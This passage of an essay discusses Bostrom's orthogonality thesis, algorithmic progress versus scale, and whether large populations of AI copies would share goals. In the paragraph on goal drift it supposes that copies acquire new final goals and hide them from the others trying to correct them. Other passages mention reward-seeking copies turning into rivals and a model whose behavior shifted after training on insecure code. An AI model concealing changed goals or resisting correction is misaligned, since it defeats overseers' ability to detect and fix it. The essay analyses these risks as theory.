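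Bostrom also thought that the members of a collective could become one mind if they were integrated more and more tightly. Because signals take time to travel between members, this could happen only in collectives that are compact or slow.

### Greater ability without greater size

The structural objection would be more worrying for forecasts of superintelligence if AI could improve only by getting bigger. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives more of his reasoning in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.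 Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

The number of operations in a training run is a different measure from the physical size of the finished system. But if developers can get more ability from the same amount of computing by using a better algorithm, which adds no delay, they can avoid some of the limits that distance and wiring impose.

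However, size and algorithms are not fully independent. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers who kept their models small might never benefit from such an improvement. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments and produce training data. Many experiments can run separately, so a loosely connected collection of machines could discover how to build a compact, highly intelligent one.

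### Which unit has the goal

Bostrom's graph depends on the assumption that the thing that thinks also has the goal. This is true of a person, or of a single model with a stable goal, but in a large system the thinking and the goal may belong to different things.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom considered software agents that could copy themselves exactly, exchange memories and download skills. He thought a population of such agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. He suggested that for some purposes it might be better to identify its members by their final values than by their bodies, personalities, memories or abilities. He called these units "teleological threads". A thread would survive as long as something continued to pursue its goal, even if every machine and memory in it had changed.

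This gives defenders of the orthogonality thesis a good reply to the argument from distance. Copies of one agent could start with the same goal and keep working toward it without contact. For example, two copies that wanted paperclips would not need to communicate to keep sharing that goal, even if they were on opposite sides of the planet.

The reply works only for certain goals. If an agent wants more paperclips to exist, its copies want the same thing. But if it wants its own reward signal to be high, as AIXI does, each copy wants a different signal to be high, and the copies could become rivals even though their programs are identical.

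Bostrom's suggestion also assumes that an agent's final values can stay the same while its skills, memories and personality change. Critics of the orthogonality thesis dispute this. If values consist partly of learned habits and concepts, downloading a new skill could change them, much as learning to write insecure code changed GPT-4o's behavior on other subjects.

Even rare changes would matter in a large population. If each of a million copies had a 0.1% chance per year of acquiring a different final goal, about 1,000 would have one after a year. The others could try to find and correct these copies, which would take much less communication than thinking together. A daily check would be enough for many purposes, and a delay of 22 milliseconds would not affect it. The hard part would be knowing what to check, especially if a copy with a new goal had reason to hide it.

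Agents can also share a goal without sharing a plan. The agents that planned routes for robots shared one task, but their robots still collided until a coordinator intervened. By Bostrom's test, a million copies with the same final goal could count as a single thread, although as planners they might be a million separate agents that often interfered with one another.

The members of a large system can also combine their knowledge without sharing a goal. A market combines what millions of buyers and sellers know about the supply of copper, and its prices can respond to a mine closure before most of them have heard about it. Yet the buyers and sellers have different goals, and the market as a whole need not have one. Similarly, a large network of AI agents working for different users might solve problems that none of the agents could solve alone, without the network having a final goal.

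Which unit to look at therefore depends on what one wants to predict. To predict what a population of copies would bring about over a century, one should ask which of them share a final goal and how well they can keep it. If the question is whether the same population could respond to a sudden attack, one should ask how many of its parts can exchange information and act on it before the attack is over. Those parts might be only the computers in a single building, even if machines all over the planet shared the goal.
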